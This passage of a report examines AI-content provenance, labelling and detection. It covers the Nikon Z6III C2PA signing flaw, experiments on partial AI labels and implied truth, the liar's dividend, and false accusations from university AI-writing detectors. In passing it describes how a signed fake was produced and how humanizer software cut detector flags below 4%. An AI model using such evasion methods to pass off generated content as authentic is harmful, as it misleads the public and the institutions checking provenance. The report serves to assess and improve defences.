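A signature is only as reliable as the device that makes it. On 27 August 2025 Nikon (2025) released new software for its Z6III camera, with a service that signed photographs under the C2PA standard to make them more credible. Eight days later it confirmed a fault. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a photographer named Adam Horshack had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could be used to sign pictures it hadn't taken. Horshack first signed a photo from a camera that lacked the signing feature, and later converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner into Nikon's raw format, loaded it into the camera and got back a signed image that a public checking tool accepted.

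Nikon suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued, but neither step was enough. The suspension stopped new users from getting certificates, while a camera that already had one could go on signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service. The checking tools available at the time, which Nikon didn't control, didn't check for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting, so they still accepted the pug picture. When Horshack forced the check, the picture failed as it should.

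The pug picture would have counted as high confidence under a simple reading of Microsoft's test because it had a valid signature and a matching hash. Young and colleagues say, however, that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high confidence without secure hardware. They recommend a newer version of C2PA in which the certificate includes how secure the signing device is, but there was no guidance yet on how to show this to the public. A tool can at least show the signer ("signed by a Nikon Z6III") instead of calling a picture "verified", and check for withdrawn certificates every time it displays a result.

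Nikon told users that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid as proof of provenance, even if nobody had misused their cameras. A news site that had displayed those credentials would have had to remove them from genuine photographs.

### Showing less or showing more

Microsoft's approach gives no verdict on most content. An AI picture that has been through a screenshot gets no notice, even if its watermark is still readable. Experiments have tested whether readers take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. China's approach reaches more AI content, but it puts official-looking notices on guesses, and wrong guesses harm people who made their own work.

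The two kinds of weak evidence should be treated differently. If one image in 200 on a platform carried a SynthID watermark, about 83% of the watermark detector's flags would be right, based on the error rates in Google's tests. At the same base rate, only 31% of flags would be right for an AI detector with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, as the earlier table showed.

This is a good argument for showing watermark results more freely than Microsoft advises, as long as the wording claims no more than the watermark detector found. "An AI tool processed this image at some point; we don't know how much it changed" would have been accurate for the photo of the pilot. A forged watermark would still make such a notice false, and many people will notice only the word "AI". Microsoft's caution makes more sense for items flagged only by an AI detector. A platform can send these to a human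 reviewer without accusing the uploader in public. The drawback is that AI content from open models, which often carries no watermark, will mostly circulate without a notice.

Both approaches pose a risk to genuine footage that has no credentials. Camera makers are equipping professionals first. In May, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that works with two models, the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II. Someone who films police violence on an old phone has no comparable system. Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of content without provenance as credentials spread, and give citizens' recordings of human rights abuses as an example of where this scepticism matters.

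One suggestion is that tools might eventually need to display a "provenance cannot be asserted" result. That notice would be accurate, but it would appear on a witness's real video as well as on a fake whose maker had stripped the marks, and anyone who wanted to discredit the real video could quote it. China's rule doesn't put a notice on content merely because it lacks a mark, but a platform's detector could still label the witness's video as suspected AI. If the witness sharpens a blurred face with an AI tool, the tool may add a watermark that appears to confirm the suspicion.

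A platform can reduce these risks by not presenting missing credentials as evidence against a recording, and by letting uploaders challenge a notice. Witnesses can help themselves by keeping the unedited original. Investigators have to settle separately whether the event happened, using the location, the date and other people's accounts.

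## How people judge content when only some of it is labelled

Platforms label some AI posts and miss others, so users have to decide what a missing label means. If they take it as a sign that a post is real, each label a platform adds also makes the AI posts it missed a little easier to believe.

### Warnings on some false headlines

After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began tagging false news stories as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Inventing a story takes much less time than checking one, so fact-checkers were bound to miss most false stories. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) suspected that many readers would assume an untagged story had passed a check, and they called the resulting rise in belief the implied truth effect.

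A reader who trusts untagged headlines more because others are tagged as false is partly right. Suppose someone thinks that half of all headlines are true and that fact-checkers tag half of the false ones. Out of 100 headlines, 50 are true, 25 are false and tagged, and 25 are false and untagged. An untagged headline is true in 50 cases out of 75, or 67%, compared with 50% if there were no tags. Pennycook and colleagues used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to show that belief in untagged headlines should rise whatever the reader's starting point. But the reader also gives this extra trust to the 25 false headlines the checkers missed.

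Labelling true headlines too could fix this. If fact-checkers also mark half of the true headlines as true, 25 true and 25 false headlines stay blank, and the chance that a blank one is true goes back to 50%.

In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, 12 of them true and 12 invented. The researchers recruited them in summer 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A control group saw no tags, while the other group saw Facebook's "disputed" tag on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered belief in a false headline by 0.0324, from 0.220 to 0.187. Belief in the untagged headlines rose by 0.0112, about equally for true and false ones. Both effects are very small, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag. Of the participants asked about the untagged headlines, 21.5%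 thought they had passed a check.

The second experiment asked 1,568 people who had said they were willing to share political content on social media whether they would consider sharing each of 16 true and 16 false headlines. One group saw a red "FALSE" stamp, designed to be hard to overlook, on 12 of the false headlines. Another group saw those stamps and a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the true headlines.

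| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

People who saw only "FALSE" stamps became more willing to share the four false headlines that had no stamp, even though the instructions explained that an unstamped headline might be unchecked. At the end, 38.3% of this group thought the unstamped headlines had been verified, compared with 16.0% of the group that saw both stamps.

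The "TRUE" stamps removed the effect and slightly reversed it, but they also made people less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp (35.2%, compared with 40.9% when no headlines were stamped). A "verified" label on some genuine photographs could likewise make people less willing to share a witness's real video that has no credentials. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 YouTube was using a label of this kind, adding "Captured with a camera" to the descriptions of videos whose C2PA record confirmed it.

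### Labels on half of the AI images

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether AI labels work like the "FALSE" stamps. The implied authenticity effect is a rise in belief in unlabelled content when other content carries AI labels. In April 2025 they recruited 877 German Instagram users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

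Each participant saw 12 mock Instagram posts, mostly about politics. Six used genuine news photographs and six used pictures made or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring, which fact-checkers at the news agency DPA had identified as fake. A control group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had taken place, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 1 (definitely authentic).

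The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a labelled picture by 0.091, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.093. Both are about 0.27 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The effects were similar even though the labels mean different things, so participants may have treated either one as a general sign to be careful. Belief in unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth as much.

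The 0.019 is an average over genuine and AI pictures. For genuine photographs alone, the rise was 0.024 and statistically significant. For unlabelled AI pictures it was 0.011, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The difference between the two was not significant either, so the experiment can't show whether labels make the AI pictures that platforms miss more credible. Some of the effect is welcome, since people ought to believe genuine news photographs.

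The participants were also younger and better at using the internet than the general public. Their average age was 31, and only 20 of the 877 were 55 or older. Older participants tended to rate the pictures as more authentic, and Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that researchers can learn little from such a sample about the people most likely to fall for fakes. The posts showed no likes or comments and hid the account's name, so participants had fewer clues than on Instagram.

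Other experiments have produced conflicting results on unlabelled content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 respondents evaluated political news posts. Respondents who saw a partly labelled set rated the unlabelled content as more authentic, as in the German experiment. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found a total effect close to zero and attributed this to two offsetting reactions. Seeing a labelled AI image led people to infer that later unlabelled AI images were authentic, but it also made them more suspicious of images in general.

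Pawelczyk and colleagues asked people whether the event happened, while Sanderson and colleagues measured whether people thought a human had made the picture, and this difference may matter. The balance between the two reactions may also shift with the number of labels, the subject or the country. The effect is small wherever it appears.

### The coverage at which the two effects cancel

Whether partial labelling helps overall depends on how much of the AI content gets a label. Let c be the coverage, meaning the share of AI posts that carry a label. Let d be the fall in belief that a label causes, and s the rise in belief in an unlabelled post. Averaged over all AI posts, belief changes by

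(1 − c) × s − c × d

This is zero when c = s / (d + s). Below that coverage, the extra trust in posts the platform missed outweighs the doubt about those it caught. In the German experiment, this coverage is 0.019 / (0.091 + 0.019), or about 17%. The next table applies the formula to the other results.

| Experiment | What people judged | Fall on labelled items | Rise on unlabelled items | Break-even coverage |
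|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, first | Accuracy of headlines | 0.0324 | 0.0112 | 26% |
| Pennycook and colleagues, second | Whether to share false headlines | 13.7 points | 6.4 points | 32% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Whether the event happened, all unlabelled pictures | 0.091 | 0.019 | 17% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | The same, unlabelled AI pictures only | 0.091 | 0.011 | 11% |

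Pennycook and colleagues gave a rule of thumb that tags do more harm than good when fact-checkers catch fewer than a third of false headlines. That threshold fits their results on sharing, but their results on belief imply one nearer a quarter.

Instagram labelled 14% of AI images in the March 2026 audit. The German averages imply that labels at that coverage raised belief in AI images by 0.004 on average, and that at the 82% Instagram reached in the September test, they lowered it by 0.071. The gain from good coverage is much larger than the loss from poor coverage, because belief in AI images could rise by at most 0.019 even if almost none were labelled.

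These break-even figures are rough. Holding the direct effect at 0.091 and using the ends of the confidence interval for the spillover gives a German figure between 6% and 25%. The 11% in the last row is more relevant, since the harm comes from unlabelled AI pictures, but it depends on a rise that could be zero. If the rise is zero, labels would help at any coverage.

A deeper problem is that each experiment in the table tested only one level of coverage, with labels on half of the AI pictures or on half or three-quarters of the false headlines. The formula assumes that d and s would stay the same at 5% or 95% coverage. There is good reason to doubt this, because someone who almost never sees a label may not draw any conclusion from an unlabelled post.

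The example of the 100 headlines shows why people's beliefs about coverage matter. A reader who thinks that fact-checkers tag half of the false headlines gives every untagged headline a 67% chance of being true. If the fact-checkers actually tag only 10%, the reader gives that 67% chance to 45 of the 50 false headlines. Even if the reader completely dismisses the five tagged ones, average belief in a false headline is 60%, up from 50% without tags. For this reader, tags reduce average belief in false headlines only if fact-checkers tag more than 25% of them.

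If the reader knows that coverage is 10%, an unlabelled headline has a 50-in-95 chance of being true, or 53%, and average belief in a false headline falls to 47%. In this simple model, even rare labels help slightly when readers know the coverage, and partial labelling backfires only when they overestimate it.

Real readers don't calculate like this, and they give tags much less weight than in the example. Still, the example suggests that a platform could reduce the harm by telling users roughly what share of AI posts it misses. Pennycook and colleagues also expected a smaller effect if people believed that most headlines went unchecked.

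The average also counts all AI posts equally. A platform that labels every harmless AI image but misses a fabricated video of a political candidate has high coverage, and the labels on the harmless images may make the video more convincing. Coverage of posts that could do serious harm is a better target, though harder to measure.

### "Is it AI?" and "Is it true?"

An AI label indicates where content came from, but people reading the news usually care more about whether a post's claim is true, and origin is often a poor guide to that. A real photograph of a flood can have a caption naming the wrong town, and a generated picture can illustrate an accurate article.

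In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 24 mock social media posts to 1,354 people, about half in the United States and half in the European Union. Each post paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI image, with six posts for each combination. Participants said whether they believed each claim. A control group saw no labels, and a second group saw a label on every AI image. In a third group, one in three AI images had no label and one in three human-made images wrongly had one.

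The two groups with labels judged 84.9% of false claims with AI images correctly, against 82.1% in the control group, a slight improvement of the kind lawmakers hoped for. However, the groups with labels were also more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with human-made images, such as real photographs out of context. Labels did not clearly change judgements of true claims with human-made images.

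Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. People in the groups with labels accepted 41% of the true claims, against 43% in the control group, and both accepted 28% of the false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed an unlabelled post had passed a check, or that the labels drew their attention to AI and away from older forms of deception.

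Labelling errors led more people to believe false claims with AI images in the third group, where some of those images had no label, than in the group with complete labels. In the survey, 75.7% of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms, but most participants thought that people would lose trust in a labelling system once they noticed its mistakes.

The study used equal numbers of all four kinds of post, unlike a real feed. The researchers found too few true posts with AI images, so they made more by rewriting the captions of false ones. They also told participants to look for false claims, which most people don't do when they scroll.

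Other studies agree that labels can hurt true content. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labels on AI images lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. One reason may be that readers assume AI made the content without human help. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labels in social media feeds, cites research by Altay and Gilardi that links distrust of AI-labelled headlines to this assumption. It also cites an experiment by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to AI-generated news images when the outlet said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it cited cost, though they still trusted the outlet less than if it had used a photograph.

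In a Chinese experiment reported in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang asked 433 people to rate the credibility of eight short science posts, all written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that an official debunking site had rejected. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice saying that the text had been detected as AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts, as in other studies, but surprisingly raised the credibility of the false ones. People's attitudes to AI affected the size of both shifts.

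This contradicts the result for false claims with AI images in the American and European sample. The Chinese experiment used text, and Lin and Zhang note that Chinese audiences tend to view AI more favourably, so some readers may have taken the notice as a sign of competence. That wouldn't explain why the accurate posts lost credibility, and eight posts on food and health are weak evidence for a general rule.

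In a study by Sanderson and colleagues, labels persuaded people that a political image involved less human work, whether or not AI had made it. The labels did not change whether people thought the image was accurate or how willing they were to engage with it.

Labels also seem to do little to make written arguments less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and named no author to the rest. On average, the messages moved support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

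The author named on the label made no significant difference to how much the message persuaded people, although 92.0% of those who saw a label believed it. Support moved 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. Even a reduction of 1.73 points would have removed less than a fifth of the persuasion. Ratings of the message's accuracy and willingness to share it didn't change significantly either.

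Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, and their label described the AI as an expert. A plainer label such as "AI-generated" on a more personal message might have had a larger effect. The study ran in July 2024, and attitudes may have changed since. Older participants were an exception to the general result, because they found messages labelled as AI-written less persuasive than those labelled as human-written.

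How much a claim depends on the item's origin may explain most of these findings. The picture of Tyson with the flag is the only evidence that he held one, so learning that AI made it removes the reason to believe he did. An argument for paying student-athletes is equally strong whether a person or AI wrote it. A true news story with an AI-generated illustration falls somewhere between, and a label on it tends to cause unjustified doubt. The null result of Sanderson and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since political images are often evidence for what they show.

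If this is roughly right, AI labels are most useful on pictures, sound and video presented as recordings of a real event. For false captions and persuasive text, a platform needs to check the claim itself, whatever its origin. *Unspectacular Feed* also cites research in which a label stating only that AI made a post had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it. Labels that warned of possible harm, with or without the AI label, discouraged sharing more.

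### Doubting real photographs

Labels and publicity about fakes can also lead people to doubt what is real. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 UK adults the same article about protests in California, from the academic news site The Conversation. Half saw the article's original press photograph, and half saw a close copy made with OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E. Some people in each half also saw a credit line or AI label under the picture. Participants could then ask to receive the site's weekly newsletter, and afterwards had to say whether the picture was AI-generated.

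Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% said it was AI; with the photographer's credit, 42.9% did. Of those who saw the AI picture, 45.8% recognised it without a label and 51.6% with one. People had to answer yes or no, so many were probably guessing, but the results still show that a small line of text under a picture has little effect.

Demand for the newsletter hardly differed between the four versions, at 36.5% to 39.3%. But people who thought the picture was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, and they rated the site's quality lower, even when the photograph was real. One participant who saw the AI label assumed that AI had written the article too.

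The ten-point gap doesn't prove that suspecting AI put people off. The researchers randomly assigned the pictures but not people's beliefs about them, and someone who already distrusts a news site may be quicker to call its photographs fake. So they looked only at the extra suspicion that the randomly assigned label caused. That suspicion lowered ratings of the site's quality. Its estimated effect on newsletter demand was also negative, but too imprecise to count as a finding.

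Doubt of this kind may be stronger when people expect a mix of human and AI content, as users of a partly labelled feed do. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as either human-written or AI-written. Presenting a profile as AI-written lowered trust in it only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of both.

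### The liar's dividend

People in trouble can exploit this doubt by dismissing real evidence as fake. In 2019, Chesney and Citron called the benefit of doing this the liar's dividend. In 2017, for example, Spain's foreign minister Alfonso Dastis called images of police violence in Catalonia "fake photos".

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults to measure how much politicians benefit from calling real scandals misinformation. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving a US politician. Some then saw a made-up response from that politician, which was an apology, a simple denial or a claim that the story was misinformation. Others saw no response. The misinformation claims either suggested that nobody can know what is true any more or blamed political opponents to rally supporters.

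Both approaches raised support for the politician across party lines when the report was in writing. Calling the story fake worked better than apologising or staying silent, and at least as well as a simple denial. It largely failed against video, except in one study where blaming opponents helped.

The video results date from when few people had seen a convincing AI-generated video of a politician. Such videos are now common, so a politician's claim that real footage is fake may sound more plausible, and video may offer less protection against such claims than it did in these experiments.

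Schiff and colleagues expected claims that a scandal was fake to work mainly by making people doubt it, but belief in the scandal did not consistently fall. Trust in the media generally did not change either. Some supporters may use the word "fake" as an excuse to stay loyal. Signed metadata on a genuine recording can convince someone who honestly wonders whether it is real, but it gives a loyal supporter no reason to change sides.

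## Student essays: detector scores and supervised exams

A wrong AI flag on an essay can do more harm than a wrong AI label on a social media post, because the student may lose marks or a place on the course. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added an AI detector in April 2023 and put its false-alarm rate at 1%. Vanderbilt University had run 75,000 papers through Turnitin in 2022. Students had written nearly all of them without AI, since ChatGPT came out only on 30 November that year, so a 1% rate would have meant about 750 wrong flags. Vanderbilt's *Guidance on AI detection and why we're disabling Turnitin's AI detector* (2023) gave this estimate as one reason for disabling the tool.

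### How the detectors arrived, and why some universities dropped them

Many universities never really chose to adopt a detector, because Turnitin added one to a product they already paid for, with less than 24 hours' notice and at first no way to disable it. Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* also argues that lecturers can click through a plagiarism report to compare a student's sentence with its source, but an AI score gives them nothing to compare.

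Research from the same year suggested that the wrong flags would fall mainly on students who are not native English speakers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) reports a test of seven detectors on essays for the TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, and on essays by American 8th-grade pupils. The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays. On the 91 TOEFL essays, their average false-alarm rate was 61.22%, according to lead author Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025). All seven detectors flagged 18 of these essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one, so a lecturer who tried one detector after another could have found grounds to suspect almost anyone in the group.

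The researchers attributed this to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text's words are to a language model. Detectors of the time tended to treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use fewer and more common words. Simplifying the wording of the American essays made the detectors flag significantly more of them.

Montclair State University's *Automatic Detection of AI Writing* reports that the university dropped Turnitin's detector in November 2023, after Michigan State, Northwestern and others had done so. Aformeziem writes in *Catching the wrong students*, a post on the blog of the British higher education think tank HEPI, that UCLA and UC San Diego followed in 2024, Waterloo in September 2025 and Curtin in January 2026.

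Australian Catholic University also gave up its detector after recording nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). A deputy vice-chancellor called the figures substantially overstated but said that the university had dismissed around a quarter of referrals. One nursing student was investigated for six months, during which her transcript read "results withheld", a serious problem for anyone applying for graduate jobs. Dismissals are only a rough guide to wrong flags, since some guilty students are cleared for lack of evidence and some innocent ones can't prove their innocence.

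### What current detectors get wrong

Commercial detectors have improved a great deal since 2023. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Epoch also had three leading AI models write 297 passages in those writers' styles, and another 297 on the same topics from plain prompts of a few words.

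| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plainly prompted AI missed | AI in an author's style missed | Blogs | Fiction | Scientific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% |

The last three columns break down the misses on style imitation by genre. Scientific prose was the hardest for all three detectors, probably because its conventions leave less room for a personal style. A lab report or literature review may therefore be harder to judge than a reflective essay. Of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms, 16 were on fiction.

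Zero false alarms in 495 passages is a good result, but by the rule of three the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or some 455 of Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers. The true limit is higher because the passages came from only 99 authors. Counting each author as a single test gives a limit of about 3%, or more than 2,200 papers. The actual rate is probably far lower than either figure, but this test can't show that.

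Epoch's authors were also established writers. Admissions essays for a competitive American master's programme in public policy are closer to student work. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on the essays from 7,462 applications submitted between 2020 and 2025. ChatGPT appeared one day before the 2022 deadline, so they counted every flag on essays from 2020 to 2022 as a false alarm. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly rates.

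| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Which label a university acts on matters more here than which detector it buys. If lecturers treat "mixed" as a reason to accuse a student, they will wrongly suspect several times more students than they otherwise would.

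The right-hand column is much higher than the middle one because each applicant wrote at least five essays. Small error rates per essay also add up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 0.3% of essays at random, a student who hands in 40 has an 11% chance of at least one wrong flag.

Before testing, Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and stray formatting. This changed the detector's classification of 1,015 essays across all six years, 865 of them from AI to not AI. A university that runs the detector on files exactly as students upload them may get more flags than the table shows.

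Isley and colleagues found no higher false-alarm rate among international applicants or applicants who had taken an English test. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review on medical students, contradicts this. In the six experiments it covers, detectors wrongly flagged a median of 55.7% of writing by non-native English speakers, compared with 3.2% of writing by native speakers.

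Better detectors probably explain much of the difference. The 2023 explanation depends on perplexity, which GPTZero still uses but Pangram doesn't. However, applicants to a selective programme may write better English than many international students. On the strictest settings, the detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of applicants, so the comparison rests on a few dozen people and could easily miss a modest bias.

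The lowest false-alarm rate in a large test comes from scientific abstracts. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT. The upper end of the confidence interval is 0.11%, a rate at which about 80 of Vanderbilt's papers would be falsely flagged.

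Pangram's miss rate was much less stable. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of AI models rewrite abstracts, and Pangram missed most of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest of the 23. Detectors they trained themselves showed the same pattern. One trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although a detector trained the same way had caught 99% of the previous model's. A detector that works in September may therefore miss most of the AI-written work students submit in November, and its low false-alarm rate won't show that this has happened.

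None of these studies tested Turnitin, the detector at the centre of most university disputes. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports a small test by Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University who also founded an AI company. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays among 81 samples. Even if all 81 had been human, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%. Turnitin says it keeps the rate below 1% and doesn't report scores under 20%.

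### When AI edits a student's own work

HEPI's 2026 survey, cited in Anh Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, found that 94% of UK undergraduates use generative AI for assessed work, but only 12% put AI-generated text directly in their submissions, up from 3% in 2024. Universities therefore see many more essays that students wrote with some help from AI than essays written by AI, and detectors are bad at estimating how much AI contributed. In Atamhenwan's test, Turnitin often overstated the AI share when 15% to 40% of the words came from AI, and understated it when 70% or more did.

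Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested AI editing on 642 published abstracts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015. The researchers then had Gemini improve the prose of each abstract, giving it only the abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten 2013 to 2015 abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 38%. For rewritten abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

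The paper treats those flags as a risk to honest students, which is fair only where the rules allow that sort of help. The instruction was to do a real rewrite, so a university that forbids AI rewriting would consider the flags correct. The researchers didn't test grammar checking, so the results don't give a rate for it. The results do show that one score can't distinguish a student who had AI polish an argument from one who had AI supply it, and text watermarks have the same limit.

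Two other findings make it hard to use one threshold for everyone. Pangram flagged 2% of untouched recent abstracts in chemistry and 27% in theology, and nobody knows how much of that gap is real AI use. When Karr and colleagues ran the AI versions through software sold to disguise AI text, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%. Students who set out to cheat may therefore be less likely to be flagged than students who used AI only to improve their sentences.

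### Setting a policy cap

A university can't limit false accusations simply by acting only on scores above 90%, because each company uses its own scale. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, proposed a way round this, which they call a policy cap. The institution starts from the error it can tolerate:

1. It fixes the highest false-alarm rate it will accept. In Jabarian and Imas's strict case this is 0.5%.
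2. It runs each detector on texts that people certainly wrote, then raises that detector's threshold until it flags no more than 0.5% of them. Jabarian and Imas had 1,992 such passages, so the cap allowed about ten wrong flags.
3. It runs each detector, at its own threshold, on texts that AI certainly wrote, and counts the misses.
4. It compares the misses. All the detectors now have about the same false-alarm rate, so the one that misses least is the best.

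The researchers had four AI models write a counterpart to each human passage. The ranges below run from the model that was easiest to detect to the one that was hardest.

| Detector | AI passages missed at a 0.5% cap | AI passages missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | over 99% | over 99% |

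GPTZero missed 100% of the AI-written passages at a 0.5% cap on false positives because of how its scores were distributed. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which means that about 14 of them scored close to the maximum. Getting below 0.5% required a threshold so high that GPTZero flagged nothing. At a 1% cap, those 14 passages were within the limit, and GPTZero missed very little.

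GPTZero disputes the result, saying the researchers mistakenly used an average of its scores for single sentences instead of its score for the whole document. The company reran the same passages on its December 2025 model and reported that it wrongly flagged one of the 1,992 human passages and missed 52 of the 7,968 AI ones. By its count, Pangram also wrongly flagged one human passage and missed 85 AI ones.

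GPTZero has an interest in this result. It tested a newer model than the one in the study and used each detector's default verdicts without a cap. Still, its objection is specific, and Epoch's test found GPTZero about as accurate as Pangram, so the 100% figure is a poor guide to the current product. The dispute does not undermine the method.

A bigger problem for universities is that the 1,992 passages were news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés, with no student essays. A threshold that wrongly flags 0.5% of novels might wrongly flag 0.1% or 3% of second-year sociology essays. A university could set the threshold using its own students' essays from before ChatGPT. By the rule of three, it would need at least 600 of them with no wrong flags to support a claim that the rate is at most 0.5%. To rule out bias against students who learned English later, it would need the same result on at least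 600 more essays by those students.

A detector can stay within its cap on wrong flags and still make many mistakes. At a cap of 0.5%, Vanderbilt would have had 375 wrong flags in a year. Limiting them to ten would require a cap of about 0.013%, and showing that a detector met it would take 22,500 old essays without a wrong flag. Jabarian and Imas tried a cap of 0.01%, at which Pangram still missed only 1% to 2% of AI passages. But their sample is much too small to test a cap that strict, because one wrong flag in 1,992 is already 0.05%.

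### From a flag to an accusation

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what staff do next. In July 2025 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, published summaries of six complaints about alleged AI use. It told universities to consider whether detectors might be biased against disabled students and those whose first language isn't English, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025).

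One summary in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) concerns an international student whose work Turnitin had flagged. The university called the student to a viva, an oral examination on the submitted work. It decided that they hadn't shown a good understanding of the work and gave a mark of zero. The student said that they had forgotten details because the viva came so long after submission, and that they had thought Grammarly, a writing aid, was allowed. The OIA upheld the complaint. Aformeziem adds that the university hadn't shown the student the evidence before the viva.

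In another case that Aformeziem describes, a student told the panel they had used Google to look up synonyms because English wasn't their first language. The panel recorded this as an admission of paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint and noted that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might work less well on non-native writers.

An autistic student offered plans and notes as evidence, but the OIA records that the panel compared the essay with the student's other work and still gave it zero. The university cleared the student only on reconsideration. According to Aformeziem, the same software had flagged an earlier piece by this student, which also turned out to be their own writing. In another case described by the OIA, Turnitin flagged a postgraduate's essay, and some of its references looked invented. The student produced earlier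 versions of the essay, but the university upheld the allegation.

Questioning students sometimes settles the matter fairly. One student admitted in a viva to using AI for a dissertation without declaring it, and the OIA rejected the student's later complaint.

These cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. The OIA's *Casework note complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* says that few AI complaints reach the OIA, although universities report rising numbers internally. The OIA also considers it good practice to treat a minor or first offence as a chance to teach the student, which limits the harm when the finding is wrong. Where the follow-up failed, it was partly because the staff meant to catch the detector's mistake already believed the flag. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, warns of this automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more credit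 than it deserves.

### Assessment that doesn't depend on detection

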